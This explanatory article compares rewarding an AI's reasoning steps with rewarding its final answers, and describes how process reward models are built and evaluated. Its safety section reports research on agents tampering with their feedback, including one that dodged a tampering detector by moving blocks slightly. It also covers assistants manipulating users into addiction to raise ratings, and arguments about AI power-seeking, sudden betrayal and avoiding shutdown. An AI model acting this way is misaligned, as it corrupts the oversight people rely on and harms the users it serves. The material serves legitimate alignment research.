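# Process-based and outcome-based supervision of AI reasoning

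## Rewarding steps, rewarding results, and the range between

Process supervision gives an AI system feedback on the individual steps it takes to reach a result, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. A mathematics teacher can similarly mark every line of a pupil's working or only the final answer. Most of the research concerns language models that solve mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can check the working, but the choice comes up for any system that takes several actions to reach a result.

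A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It first learns from an enormous body of text, and developers then adjust it for particular uses. In recent years, they have also trained models to write out intermediate work before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then gives an explanation to fit. A reasoning model works through the riddle line by line, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. The text before the answer is the model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought or reasoning trace.

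Developers improve such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in the publication Transformer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing the next step or token, given the problem and the steps so far. A reward is called verifiable when it comes from a program that compares the answer with a known one or runs code against tests. When no program can judge an attempt, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how the attempt would be judged, and use its predictions as the reward.

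### A right answer with a wrong step

Outcome-based supervision can reward a solution that process-based supervision would mark as wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and includes an example. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The answer is 12, and a model trained only on final answers gave 12. It first calculated correctly that three outings times two masks makes six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two.

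The researchers said they picked this example because it was bad. A more ordinary solution from the same work fails in the opposite way. In the problem, a bird flies south for 10 hours at 30 miles per hour, north for 2 hours at 18, then south again for 5 hours at 22, and the question is how far apart its two homes are. The model computed all three distances correctly but added them together, when it should have subtracted the northward leg. It answered 446 miles instead of 374.

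To label steps, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. Applied to the two solutions, the rule gives these labels:

| What the model wrote | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Masks: 3 × 2 = 6 a day | no feedback | correct |
| Masks: "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | no feedback | incorrect |
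| Masks: final answer 12 | correct | incorrect |
| Bird: 10 × 30 = 300 miles south | no feedback | correct |
| Bird: 2 × 18 = 36 miles north | no feedback | correct |
| Bird: 5 × 22 = 110 miles south | no feedback | correct |
| Bird: 300 + 36 + 110 = 446 | no feedback | incorrect |
| Bird: final answer 446 | incorrect | incorrect |

If a developer trains on the result, the mask solution gets the full reward, even for its nonsense sentence, while the bird solution gets nothing for its three good calculations. With step labels, the mask solution gets credit only for its first line. The number 12 is correct but gets no credit because it comes after a mistake.

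Process and outcome supervision give similar information about many solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI note in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that the two methods give the same information about a solution without errors. When the answer is wrong, both reveal that a mistake exists, though only process supervision locates it. The harder case is a solution that reaches the right answer through mistaken steps, because checking the answer won't reveal them. Uesato and colleagues call these mistakes trace errors and tracked them separately because, unlike wrong answers, they are not easy to filter out. The problem did not disappear with better models. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on outcomes alone raised accuracy in mathematics while the arithmetic and consistency of individual steps got worse.

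### The range between

Most systems fall between purely process-based and purely outcome-based supervision. Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, the organisation that built the research assistant Elicit, described this spectrum in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022). At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly. At the other, developers tune the whole system at once based on how good its results are. Ought favours the process end because it considers it safer and because some tasks offer no outcomes to learn from.

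To build an outcome-based search engine, designers represent documents and queries as points in a mathematical space and adjust the whole system until users rate the retrieved documents highly. For a process-based version, they first write down how an ideal judge would assess a search result. They split a question such as whether the result is trustworthy into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and train a separate network on each. An intermediate design keeps these separate networks and uses user ratings only to set the weights that combine their outputs.

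Question answering has a similar range. Developers can train one network to go from question to answer, or train separate networks to turn the question into search queries, pull relevant extracts out of the results, and condense long answers into short ones. Each of these separate networks learns from human demonstrations or feedback. A system between these two extremes keeps the parts separate but learns whichever queries lead to highly rated answers. Ought puts WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, in this middle region.

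The third example, a business adviser, does not involve written reasoning. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns that followed trades, product launches and hiring, so it favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, before anyone knows how they turned out. The compromise is to imitate human decisions but use predicted long-term results to choose among several that look equally good beforehand.

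In all three compromises, feedback about the final result decides only some of the choices: a few weights, the wording of queries, a tie between good options. How much this feedback decides seems a better guide to a system's place on the range than how many parts the system has. MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, has three named components, including one that looks like a model of the world. Ought still classes it as outcome-based, because its developers trained the three together to maximise reward, and nothing in that training ensures that a component does what its name suggests.

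It is hard to say what counts as a step. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (updated 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that every step a model prints is the outcome of a computation nobody sees. He writes that, viewed this way, calling supervision of those steps process-based is "almost a shell game". Ought concedes part of this, holding that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent.

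Byrnes also found that people use the same label for different proposals. He reads Ought as mainly wanting to limit the amount of unseen computation in each step. In the version he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, a system may think for five hours in complete privacy, as long as it has no contact with the outside world during that time and its feedback comes from people who judge the step it proposes without waiting to see the results. Someone could accept one of these proposals without accepting the other.

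### Four questions that run together

Saying that a system "uses process supervision" doesn't specify what gets scored, by what standard, who or what assigns the score, or how developers use it. Published work includes nearly every combination of these choices.

Supervision can score an answer, a whole solution or a step. Lightman and colleagues labelled whole solutions either by checking the final answer or by using a large reward model that had learned from step labels, and they called both methods outcome supervision. The mask solution would pass an answer check, but a good judge of the whole solution would fail it. Steps can also be hard to label, because once a solution contains an error, it is unclear what it would mean for a later step to be correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels prefixes, which consist of the problem and all the steps so far. Once a prefix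 contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too.

The standard causes more confusion. One standard is validity: a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. The other is the chance of success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of the first *t* steps of a solution to problem *x* as

*q*ₜ = Pr(final answer is correct | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

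the probability that a solution which begins this way will end in the right answer. After the second step of the mask solution, validity is zero. The chance of success is close to one, since the model has already written 12 and only needs to copy it. The reverse happens as well. A step can be perfectly true and lead nowhere, and Lightman and colleagues gave their annotators a "neutral" label partly for poor suggestions that are technically valid.

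Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) warn in a footnote to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that researchers call a model that scores each step of a solution a process reward model (PRM) whether it judges steps by validity or by success. Some labelling rules mix the two standards. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark a step if it stated something incorrect, which tests validity, or if nobody could still reach the right solution without undoing it, which tests success. The two tests will usually agree in school mathematics, but there is less reason to expect agreement where a dishonest step can help reach the desired result.

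The scorer can be a person, a program or another model. Scoring steps usually requires a person or a model, but a program can sometimes do it. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* has language models make explicit claims about chess positions in a fixed format, so that a program can check each claim against a chess engine. A model can also supply process supervision when its own training contained only outcome supervision. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to read a solution, label each step, and then predict whether the outcome is correct, with a reward that depends only on that prediction. The model still became good at labelling steps, apparently because checking them helps in judging the result, and it beat every trained PRM in the comparison at finding first mistakes. Gadetsky and colleagues train a step scorer without human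 labels for either steps or outcomes, using the probabilities a language model assigns to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step.

Finally, a score can be used to train the policy or only to select among its attempts. In selection, the model produces many solutions and the reward model picks the one to keep. Lightman and colleagues used their step scores only for selection. They state that "supervision" in their paper means the labels given to the reward model, and that they did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), opens by describing a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which a reader would naturally take to mean that the problem-solving model received those rewards. Further down the page, OpenAI explains that the scores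 were used to rank finished solutions. The difference matters for any claim about safety, because selection does not train the policy to reason differently.

### Not a matter of algorithm, or of visible working

The distinction between process and outcome supervision is separate from the one between supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues agree that process supervision tends to go with supervised learning, and outcome supervision with reinforcement learning. Their most process-based method was imitation of solutions that people had written, and their most outcome-based method was reinforcement learning on final answers. But the second method also trained the model by imitation. The researchers sampled 96 solutions per problem, kept those with the right answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle, so only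 the final answer determined what the model imitated. They also combined a similar reinforcement learning algorithm with process supervision, using a process reward model to score 96 candidates for each next step and keep the best one before moving on.

Whether supervision is process-based or outcome-based depends on where the feedback came from, which the code may not show. A person who rates individual steps might be judging the reasoning in them or looking ahead to see how each one turned out, and the resulting files of step labels would look alike.

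A model can write out its reasoning without being process-supervised. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, to put its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and in places the model checked its work and tried other approaches. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the required format. A rule could check the format, but neither part of the reward depended on whether any sentence in the reasoning was true. R1-Zero therefore learned from outcomes, as the mask model did.

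Written reasoning makes process supervision practical because a person can read a sentence about face masks and mark it wrong, which nobody can do with the numbers passing through a neural network. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning may take place in those numbers, so a person who marks the sentences may not be marking the process that produced the answer.

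## The safety argument for rewarding steps and the objections to it

Some researchers argue that rewarding a model's written steps is safer than rewarding its results, even if those steps show only part of what the model computes. Ought bases its case on the risks of having a capable system optimise an imperfect measure of success.

Nobody can write down an objective such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it. Developers therefore train on a measurable proxy, such as user ratings or profit, which does not fully separate what is good from what seems good. In 2022, Ought thought that AI systems were not yet good at exploiting this gap, but it expected that to change. A more capable system has more ways to score well on the proxy. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution takes less effort than doing the job, training will eventually favour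 it. Ought believes this could lead to a catastrophe in which AI systems take control from people.

The alternative is to trust a system because of how it works. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Archaeologists trust their dates for the oldest stone tools because they can reason about the sediment layer the tools lie in. If people understood the role of each part of an AI system, and had good reasons to believe the part would fulfil it, they would not need to train the system on a score for its results, so it would have no such score to game.

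Ought calls this "safety by construction" in a heading, but the text below it says only that developers "may be able to avoid this failure mode". The weaker wording is more accurate, because approval is also a proxy. A model rewarded for steps people approve of will learn to produce steps that look good to them. Byrnes expects the explanations attached to those steps to drift into subtle manipulation, and into disinformation wherever the judges cannot check. He still tends to accept Karnofsky's answer that process supervision replaces a dangerous kind of gaming with a milder one, because making proposals look better than they are is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control.

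### Tasks without a measurable result

Ought's other reason concerns usefulness. People want help with government policy, AI alignment research and forecasts decades ahead, but outcome data for such tasks is expensive or impossible to collect. It is much easier to collect for tasks like keeping people engaged with videos or persuading them in a short conversation. Developers who can train only on outcomes will therefore tend to build systems that are better at predicting consequences over thirty minutes than over thirty years.

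Training on steps instead requires someone to divide the long task into short ones that make sense on their own. Ought gives the example of finding out whether iron supplements would help or harm a particular person. The researcher makes the question precise and searches for papers. They then check whether each paper studied people similar to this person, reports a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and has a low enough risk of bias. They discard the papers that fail and combine the rest. If none remain, they relax the question and search again. A supervisor can demonstrate or check each of these tasks without waiting to see what the supplement does.

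Ought admits that this procedure is far from great, and its claim about long tasks depends on finding a good one. Medical researchers already have standards for reviewing evidence, but it is much less clear which steps a supervisor should approve in a thirty-year forecast.

### Tampering with feedback

Uesato and colleagues make a narrower argument about tampering, which occurs when an AI system corrupts the feedback it learns from. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy. The ratings go up, although the user might not have endorsed this beforehand.

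In a hypothetical example of how the choice of reward matters, a user rates an AI assistant out of ten every day for five days. On the first day, the assistant can either help with a tax form or steer the user towards an addictive game.

| Action on day 1 | Rating on day 1 | Ratings on days 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the tax form | 7 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 31 |
| Steer towards the game | 4 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 40 |

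If developers train on total ratings, the game scores higher than the tax form, 40 to 31. But if they judge each action by the rating it gets when the assistant takes it, the tax form scores higher, 7 to 4. The user may still give nines later in the week, but training credits those to whatever the assistant does on those days. Process-based feedback stops training from favouring an action because it influences the user's future preferences, though Uesato and colleagues note that it does not directly prevent such actions.

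Even when training considers only one action at a time, it can reward steering if the steering affects the user before the first rating. Suppose the game has already made the user easier to please by then, so that the user adds five points to any rating. Steering now gets 4 + 5 = 9 and beats the tax form. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a remedy in which the algorithm draws two actions independently from the policy at each step. The assistant carries out one, and the user rates the other, which is only suggested. Training uses that rating to make the suggested action more or less likely.

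Let *p* be the probability that the assistant actually carries out the steering. The user's mood depends on what the assistant did, not on the suggestion, so the average ratings are:

- suggestion to help with the tax form: 7 + 5*p*
- suggestion to steer towards the game: 4 + 5*p*

Helping stays three points ahead whatever *p* is. More generally, if training uses ratings of the action the assistant carried out, it favours the action *a* with the highest value of

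δ(*s*, *a*) + E[*c* | *s*, *a*],

where δ(*s*, *a*) is the user's true approval of that action in situation *s*, and the second term is the average distortion *c* that the action causes in the rating. Decoupled approval favours the action with the highest δ(*s*, *a*) alone, because the distortion no longer depends on the action being rated.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, and the researchers acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering do not. If the game made the user fonder of games but no fonder of tax help, the averages would be 7 for helping and 4 + 5*p* for steering. Steering would then have the higher average whenever *p* was above 0.6, so an assistant that already steered most of the time would learn to do it more. The proof also assumes that the user knows enough to judge an action's long-term effects correctly.

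The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback the agent learns from, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing the blocks. The comparison covered two standard families of algorithms: Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

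| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of each action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of each action, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
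| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from judging one action at a time. Agents trained that way tampered if they came across the blocks while collecting apples, but they did not seek them out. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients, agents tampered only as often as an agent whose feedback was secure.

The penalty for detected tampering failed. The agent learned to spin between the blocks and move each one slightly at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. This supports the argument of Uesato and colleagues that penalties work only against tampering that developers can detect. However, the test favoured approval in one respect, because the approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, and people judging difficult work would be much less reliable. In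 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested the argument for approval on language models, using a method they called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). They found that MONA prevented multi-step reward hacking that occurred under ordinary reinforcement learning.

Karnofsky applies similar reasoning to AI systems that act in the world. In his version of process supervision, the AI thinks in private and then proposes steps, which people judge. As Byrnes explains it, people audit a small fraction of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each audit changes only the thinking that led to that proposal. The aim is to prevent a gradual process in which an AI gains a little money or influence unnoticed, this helps it do the task, and training reinforces the behaviour until it becomes bold and skilful. Byrnes agrees that the method would prevent this, but he objects to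 its drawbacks and to the problems it leaves unsolved.

### The limits of human understanding

People can only approve steps they understand, and this may limit what a process-supervised system can do. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design. Developers can train a system to arrange a chip's components by measuring power consumption and area, but they would need detailed expert knowledge of chip layout to supervise the process.

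Byrnes thinks the limit is severe. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question might be excellent, but an auditor who has not followed the project can hardly tell. Because the AI gets no reward for a finished aeroplane, the auditor has to identify this proposal, among perhaps a million similar ones, as the one that moves the project forward, and confirming that the question is reasonable would not be enough. To do that, the auditor would have to redo much of the work.

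Requests for information raise a similar problem. An AI might propose buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor cannot see whether the AI is unsure, and can only reward requests that look as though they would resolve uncertainty. Byrnes concludes that the alignment tax, the performance lost by using a safer method, could be infinite, meaning that an AI trained this way would never accomplish anything significant.

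The best reply is to improve the judges. Uesato and colleagues suggest training people, working with experts, and using AI systems to help evaluate the work, for instance by having them debate in front of a human judge. They also say that process feedback selects for steps people understand, which may make the work easier to follow. Byrnes accepts that thorough, AI-assisted audits would reduce the problem but doubts that they would eliminate it. His estimate also depends on his guess that future AI will learn roughly the way a human brain does during its lifetime. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models, and in 2023 he thought the tax on existing systems might be zero or even negative. The experiments in mathematics tested that possibility.

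The size of the tax also depends on the alternative. For a policy decision with no usable outcome data, there may be no outcome-trained system to compete with. As a general rule, Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. This advice is sensible for chips, but it is harder to follow when a measure seems complete and developers discover only after heavy optimisation that it was not.

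### Judges who predict results

A person may approve a step only because they expect it to work. The user in the earlier example might rate help with the tax form a seven because they expect it to save them money. They judge the help before seeing the result, but they are still predicting that result, so rewarding steps this way may seem to be a form of outcome supervision.

In decoupled approval, however, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues intend the judge to consider an action's long-term effects, which is why their algorithm can optimise one action at a time. The method offers protection because the action cannot alter the judge's prediction. A user who realises on the first day that the game would make them easier to please can count this as a harm and give the game a four, even though the same user is giving nines by the second day.

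This defence is weaker if judges learn from results. Suppose the developers notice that users who were steered towards the game report high satisfaction, and they tell their raters to approve of steering. The inflated satisfaction scores then still influence the reward, only more slowly. Judges therefore need a standard other than the measure that the AI can corrupt. Ought's emphasis on understanding why a step is good provides one, but it also brings back the problem of steps that nobody understands.

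### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

An assistant could recommend one harmless game a week and leave its user addicted after a year. The user might approve of every recommendation and still object to the result. Uesato and colleagues point out that decisions that look harmless can have large effects when combined. They use this point against developers who hope to detect and penalise tampering, but it applies equally to people who judge single steps, particularly if they audit only a few steps and know little about the rest of the project.

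Supporters of rewarding steps reply that training gives the model no incentive to form such a plan, because the benefit comes only at the end and the early steps get no credit for it. This fits the results in REALab, where agents trained on approval of single actions took opportunities to tamper but did not act to create new ones. Harm can still build up without a plan, just as most large computer programs contain faults even though programmers could explain each line.

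A whole plan might also fit inside one step. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues caution that optimising one action at a time may not be enough if a single action can do a lot. An agent that moves around a room collecting apples can do little in one action, while an AI that thinks for hours and then drafts an email can do much more. Developers could make the steps smaller, but then it would be harder to tell from each step where the work was heading.

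### What the model is aiming at

People can approve of a model's behaviour without knowing what goals it has acquired. Byrnes distinguishes the gradual slide into power-seeking, which Karnofsky's method addresses, from the harder problem of an AI that never seeks power during training but suddenly does so when it has a real opportunity.

He gives a reason to expect this even under process supervision. An AI that thinks for a long time between proposals will get better rewards if it plans ahead, invents new strategies, recognises what it is confused about and predicts how the auditor will react. Because the auditor cares about the future, the AI will also form expectations about the distant future to help it predict the audit. Those expectations accompany high rewards, so the AI may come to want certain futures for their own sake. In familiar situations, those desires would help it pass audits,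 so training would reinforce them. They might conflict with the auditor's approval only in a situation unlike anything in training, when it could be too late to correct the AI.

Ought's answer is to limit the amount of computation that nobody can inspect, which gives the AI less opportunity to develop knowledge that people cannot follow. Byrnes agrees that this would remove his worry about a sudden betrayal, but he doubts that an AI limited in this way could do much useful work.

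Karnofsky responds that process supervision makes dangerous goals noticeably less likely than outcome-based training does, because it does not reinforce the pursuit of unintended outcomes. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky (2023) expects that using largely outcome-based training to push AI systems towards ever more creative work would encourage goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. It would also teach the systems to avoid only those dangerous actions that overseers can catch and punish. Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, broadly agrees with this prediction.

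Soares and Karnofsky disagree about whether a model trained mostly by imitation would be safe. They discussed a hypothetical model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It learns to imitate an alignment researcher and receives only about ten episodes of reinforcement learning. Soares expects even this model to be dangerous. He argues that original research involves removing obstacles, keeping options open and reconsidering one's aims, so a model that imitates researchers well enough to do original work would pick up these habits too. He thinks the model would need much more training to learn a reliable aversion to dangerous actions. Karnofsky considers this outcome possible but much less likely than Soares does.

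No experiment described so far can settle this, because the agents in REALab had no comparable ability to plan. Byrnes is willing to entertain the claim that "however bad process-based supervision is, outcome-based supervision is even worse". If true, this would be a reason to prefer process supervision, but not to rely on it alone. Inferring a model's aims from its written steps also depends on faithfulness, which is how accurately those steps reflect what produced the answer.

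### Pressure to optimise the whole system

Developers may abandon process supervision even if it is safer. Ought considers both approaches attractors, meaning that developers who commit to one find it hard to move away, but it thinks outcome-based systems attract more strongly. A team might start with components that each have a clear purpose, then adjust them all together to improve one overall measure. The measure will almost always go up, but the components gradually stop doing what they were designed for, and people can no longer interpret them separately. Ought notes that computer vision and language processing went through this change, and that by 2022 the older, more structured systems performed much worse on standard benchmarks.

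Ought also describes how a process-based system might resist being optimised for results. One component proposes changing some weights because the change would improve results, and another rejects the proposal because it would leave part of the system without a clear role. Ought admits that this mechanism protects only individual systems and assumes a fairly clear line between components with a clear role and those without one. A commenter on the post asked why the system's maintainers would include this rule when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for results.

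The same commenter suggested cost as a better defence. A company that makes robotic arms could train one network to go directly from camera images to movements, or it could combine a general vision network with a general movement network, whose training costs many other products could share. Another comment noted that a system optimised only for results may fail outside the conditions it was trained in, which its owners have their own reasons to worry about. Both considerations favour separate components, but neither gives developers a reason to stop using results to train each component.

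Ought did not think process supervision had to be adopted everywhere. It expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would probably switch to process supervision for the most important uses, provided someone had already learned how to do it well. It also hoped laws and professional norms would help, and thought small amounts of outcome-based optimisation would be tolerable. Developers of leading reasoning models have since moved towards training them mainly on outcomes, as the commenter's question implied.

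## How a process reward model is built

Rewarding steps takes many more judgements than rewarding answers, and people cannot mark every step a model writes during training. Researchers therefore label the steps of a limited set of solutions and train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the labels for new solutions. The PRM takes a problem and a partial solution and outputs a score for the latest step. The meaning of that score depends mostly on where the labels came from.

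### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators each problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to identify the first major mistake. Because their budget was small, they chose only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. They had a fifth of the solutions labelled more than once, then removed annotators who often disagreed with the others and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels, or about six labels from each judgement of where a solution went wrong. The dataset was too small to train a PRM from scratch, so they started from an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether the final answer is correct, and adjusted it using the step labels.

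PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, is about eighty times larger. Its labellers used three labels:

- Neutral: the step is correct, reasonable in context, and contains only calculations that are easy to verify.
- Positive: the step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Negative: any other step.

In the bird problem, for example, a line saying that the bird flies for 17 hours in total would be neutral because it is true but doesn't help. The rules cover more than validity, so a labeller who followed them strictly would mark a correct step negative if it skipped over a calculation that was hard to check.

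The labellers knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. At first they compared several alternatives for each step, which produced repetitive data. Later they worked through complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. The full dataset has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Excluding quality checks and unfinished work leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

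Most of these solutions were "convincing wrong answers", which the current PRM rated highly even though their final answers were wrong. The PRM must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of them, and a human label will show which one. Over ten rounds, the researchers sampled solutions, sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to labellers, and retrained the PRM. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the human labellers, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

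Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct. The data therefore gives a PRM few examples like the face-mask solution, where a bad step comes before a correct answer.

To check the labellers, the researchers marked the mistakes in some solutions themselves. Candidates had to agree with these marks on at least 75% of 30 test questions before joining the main project. Each round then included 10 to 20 more check problems, and the researchers removed labellers whose work got much worse.

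### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a language model and an answer checker. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate that potential, they have a model called the completer finish the solution several times from that step, and a program checks the final answer of each completion, or rollout.

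With *N* rollouts, of which *k* reach the correct answer, the step can receive either of two labels:

- hard label = 1 if *k* ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise
- soft label = *k*/*N*

If three of eight rollouts from a step succeed, the step's hard label is 1 and its soft label is 3/8 = 0.375. The hard label would also be 1 if only one rollout succeeded, or if all eight did.

Wang and colleagues ran eight rollouts from each step of about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH, a collection of harder, competition-style problems. They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts of a large completer matched the human labels 86% of the time. More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, probably because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer from a bad step.

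The method requires a lot of computation. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li et al., 2024) points out that a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 completions. In the paper's experiments, collecting the labels and training a PRM this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the cost with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. It uses binary search to find the first error, since a PRM can learn from labels up to that point. Suppose a 16-step solution reaches a wrong answer and the first error is in step 11:

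1. Rollouts from the end of step 8 sometimes succeed, so the error comes later.
2. Rollouts from the end of step 12 all fail, so the error is in steps 9 to 12.
3. Rollouts from the end of step 10 sometimes succeed, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. Rollouts from the end of step 11 all fail, so step 11 contains the first error.

With eight rollouts at each point, the search needs about 32 rollouts in total, while testing all 16 steps needs 128. The search works only if rollouts that start after an error never succeed and those that start before it sometimes do.

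OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts and searches some of them for errors in turn. It favours wrong answers that started from a promising partial solution, much as PRM800K favoured convincing ones. One part of the formula for choosing a rollout is

*Q* = 0.5^(1 − *m*) × 0.9^(*L*/500),

where *m* is the share of rollouts from the same starting point that succeeded, and *L* is the length of this rollout in tokens. A 500-token failure scores 0.83 if seven of the eight rollouts from its starting point succeeded, but only 0.49 if one did. Another part of the formula favours starting points that the algorithm has seldom visited. For the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, while testing every step produced 200,000.

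### Chance of success is not validity

A rollout label measures the chance of success, so the false second line of the mask solution would get a hard label of 1 and a soft label close to 1. The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where a weak completer may fail eight times after a good step.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this noise in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The team, which works on Alibaba's Qwen language models, had trained PRMs on rollout labels with disappointing results. They then compared labels from rollouts, human annotators, and a language model asked to judge each step directly.

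Their main test was *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which the Qwen team had also built. A model reads a solution and must either find the first wrong step or conclude that there isn't one. The 3,400 solutions cover four sets of problems, from GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise labelled them, and three had to agree on each label. The team discarded a solution if no three of five annotators agreed, which happened about 30% of the time.

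The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with errors and one on solutions without. A model that approves everything gets zero. One PRM trained on rollouts found the error in 12.1% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and approved 54.4% of the correct ones, so its F1 was

2 × 12.1 × 54.4 / (12.1 + 54.4) = 19.8.

Zhang and colleagues also measured best-of-8 accuracy, which is how often the final answer is right when the PRM picks one of eight solutions.

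| Source of step labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging model (Qwen data) | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection, even though the human-labelled dataset was the smallest. Rollout labels did well on easy problems. The larger rollout-trained PRM scored 74.0 on GSM8K, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. But on Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on human labels led by 44.3 to 19.8. These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that rollout labels were 86% accurate, because the researchers checked labels only on grade-school problems.

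The difference was largest on solutions that, like the mask one, had a right answer but a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 3.8% of them, while the same base model trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Such solutions are common on hard problems. The ProcessBench annotators found errors in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems.

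Best-of-8 accuracy gives a different ranking because it depends only on the final answer, so a PRM is not penalised for scoring a flawed solution highly if the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that optimising PRMs for this measure makes them more like ORMs. Four of the publicly released PRMs they examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in over 40% of solutions.

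The remedy was to keep a solution only if the rollouts and the judging model agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the rest worked roughly as well as all the judge's labels. PRMs trained on a larger version of the filtered dataset had F1 scores of 73.5 and 78.3.

Researchers disagree about whether hard or soft labels are better. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Luo and colleagues found that step classification was more accurate with soft labels (70.1%) than with hard labels (63.3%). Zhang and colleagues saw little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that noise had hidden the difference, and that soft labels penalise correct steps merely because the problem is difficult.

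### Labels for proofs

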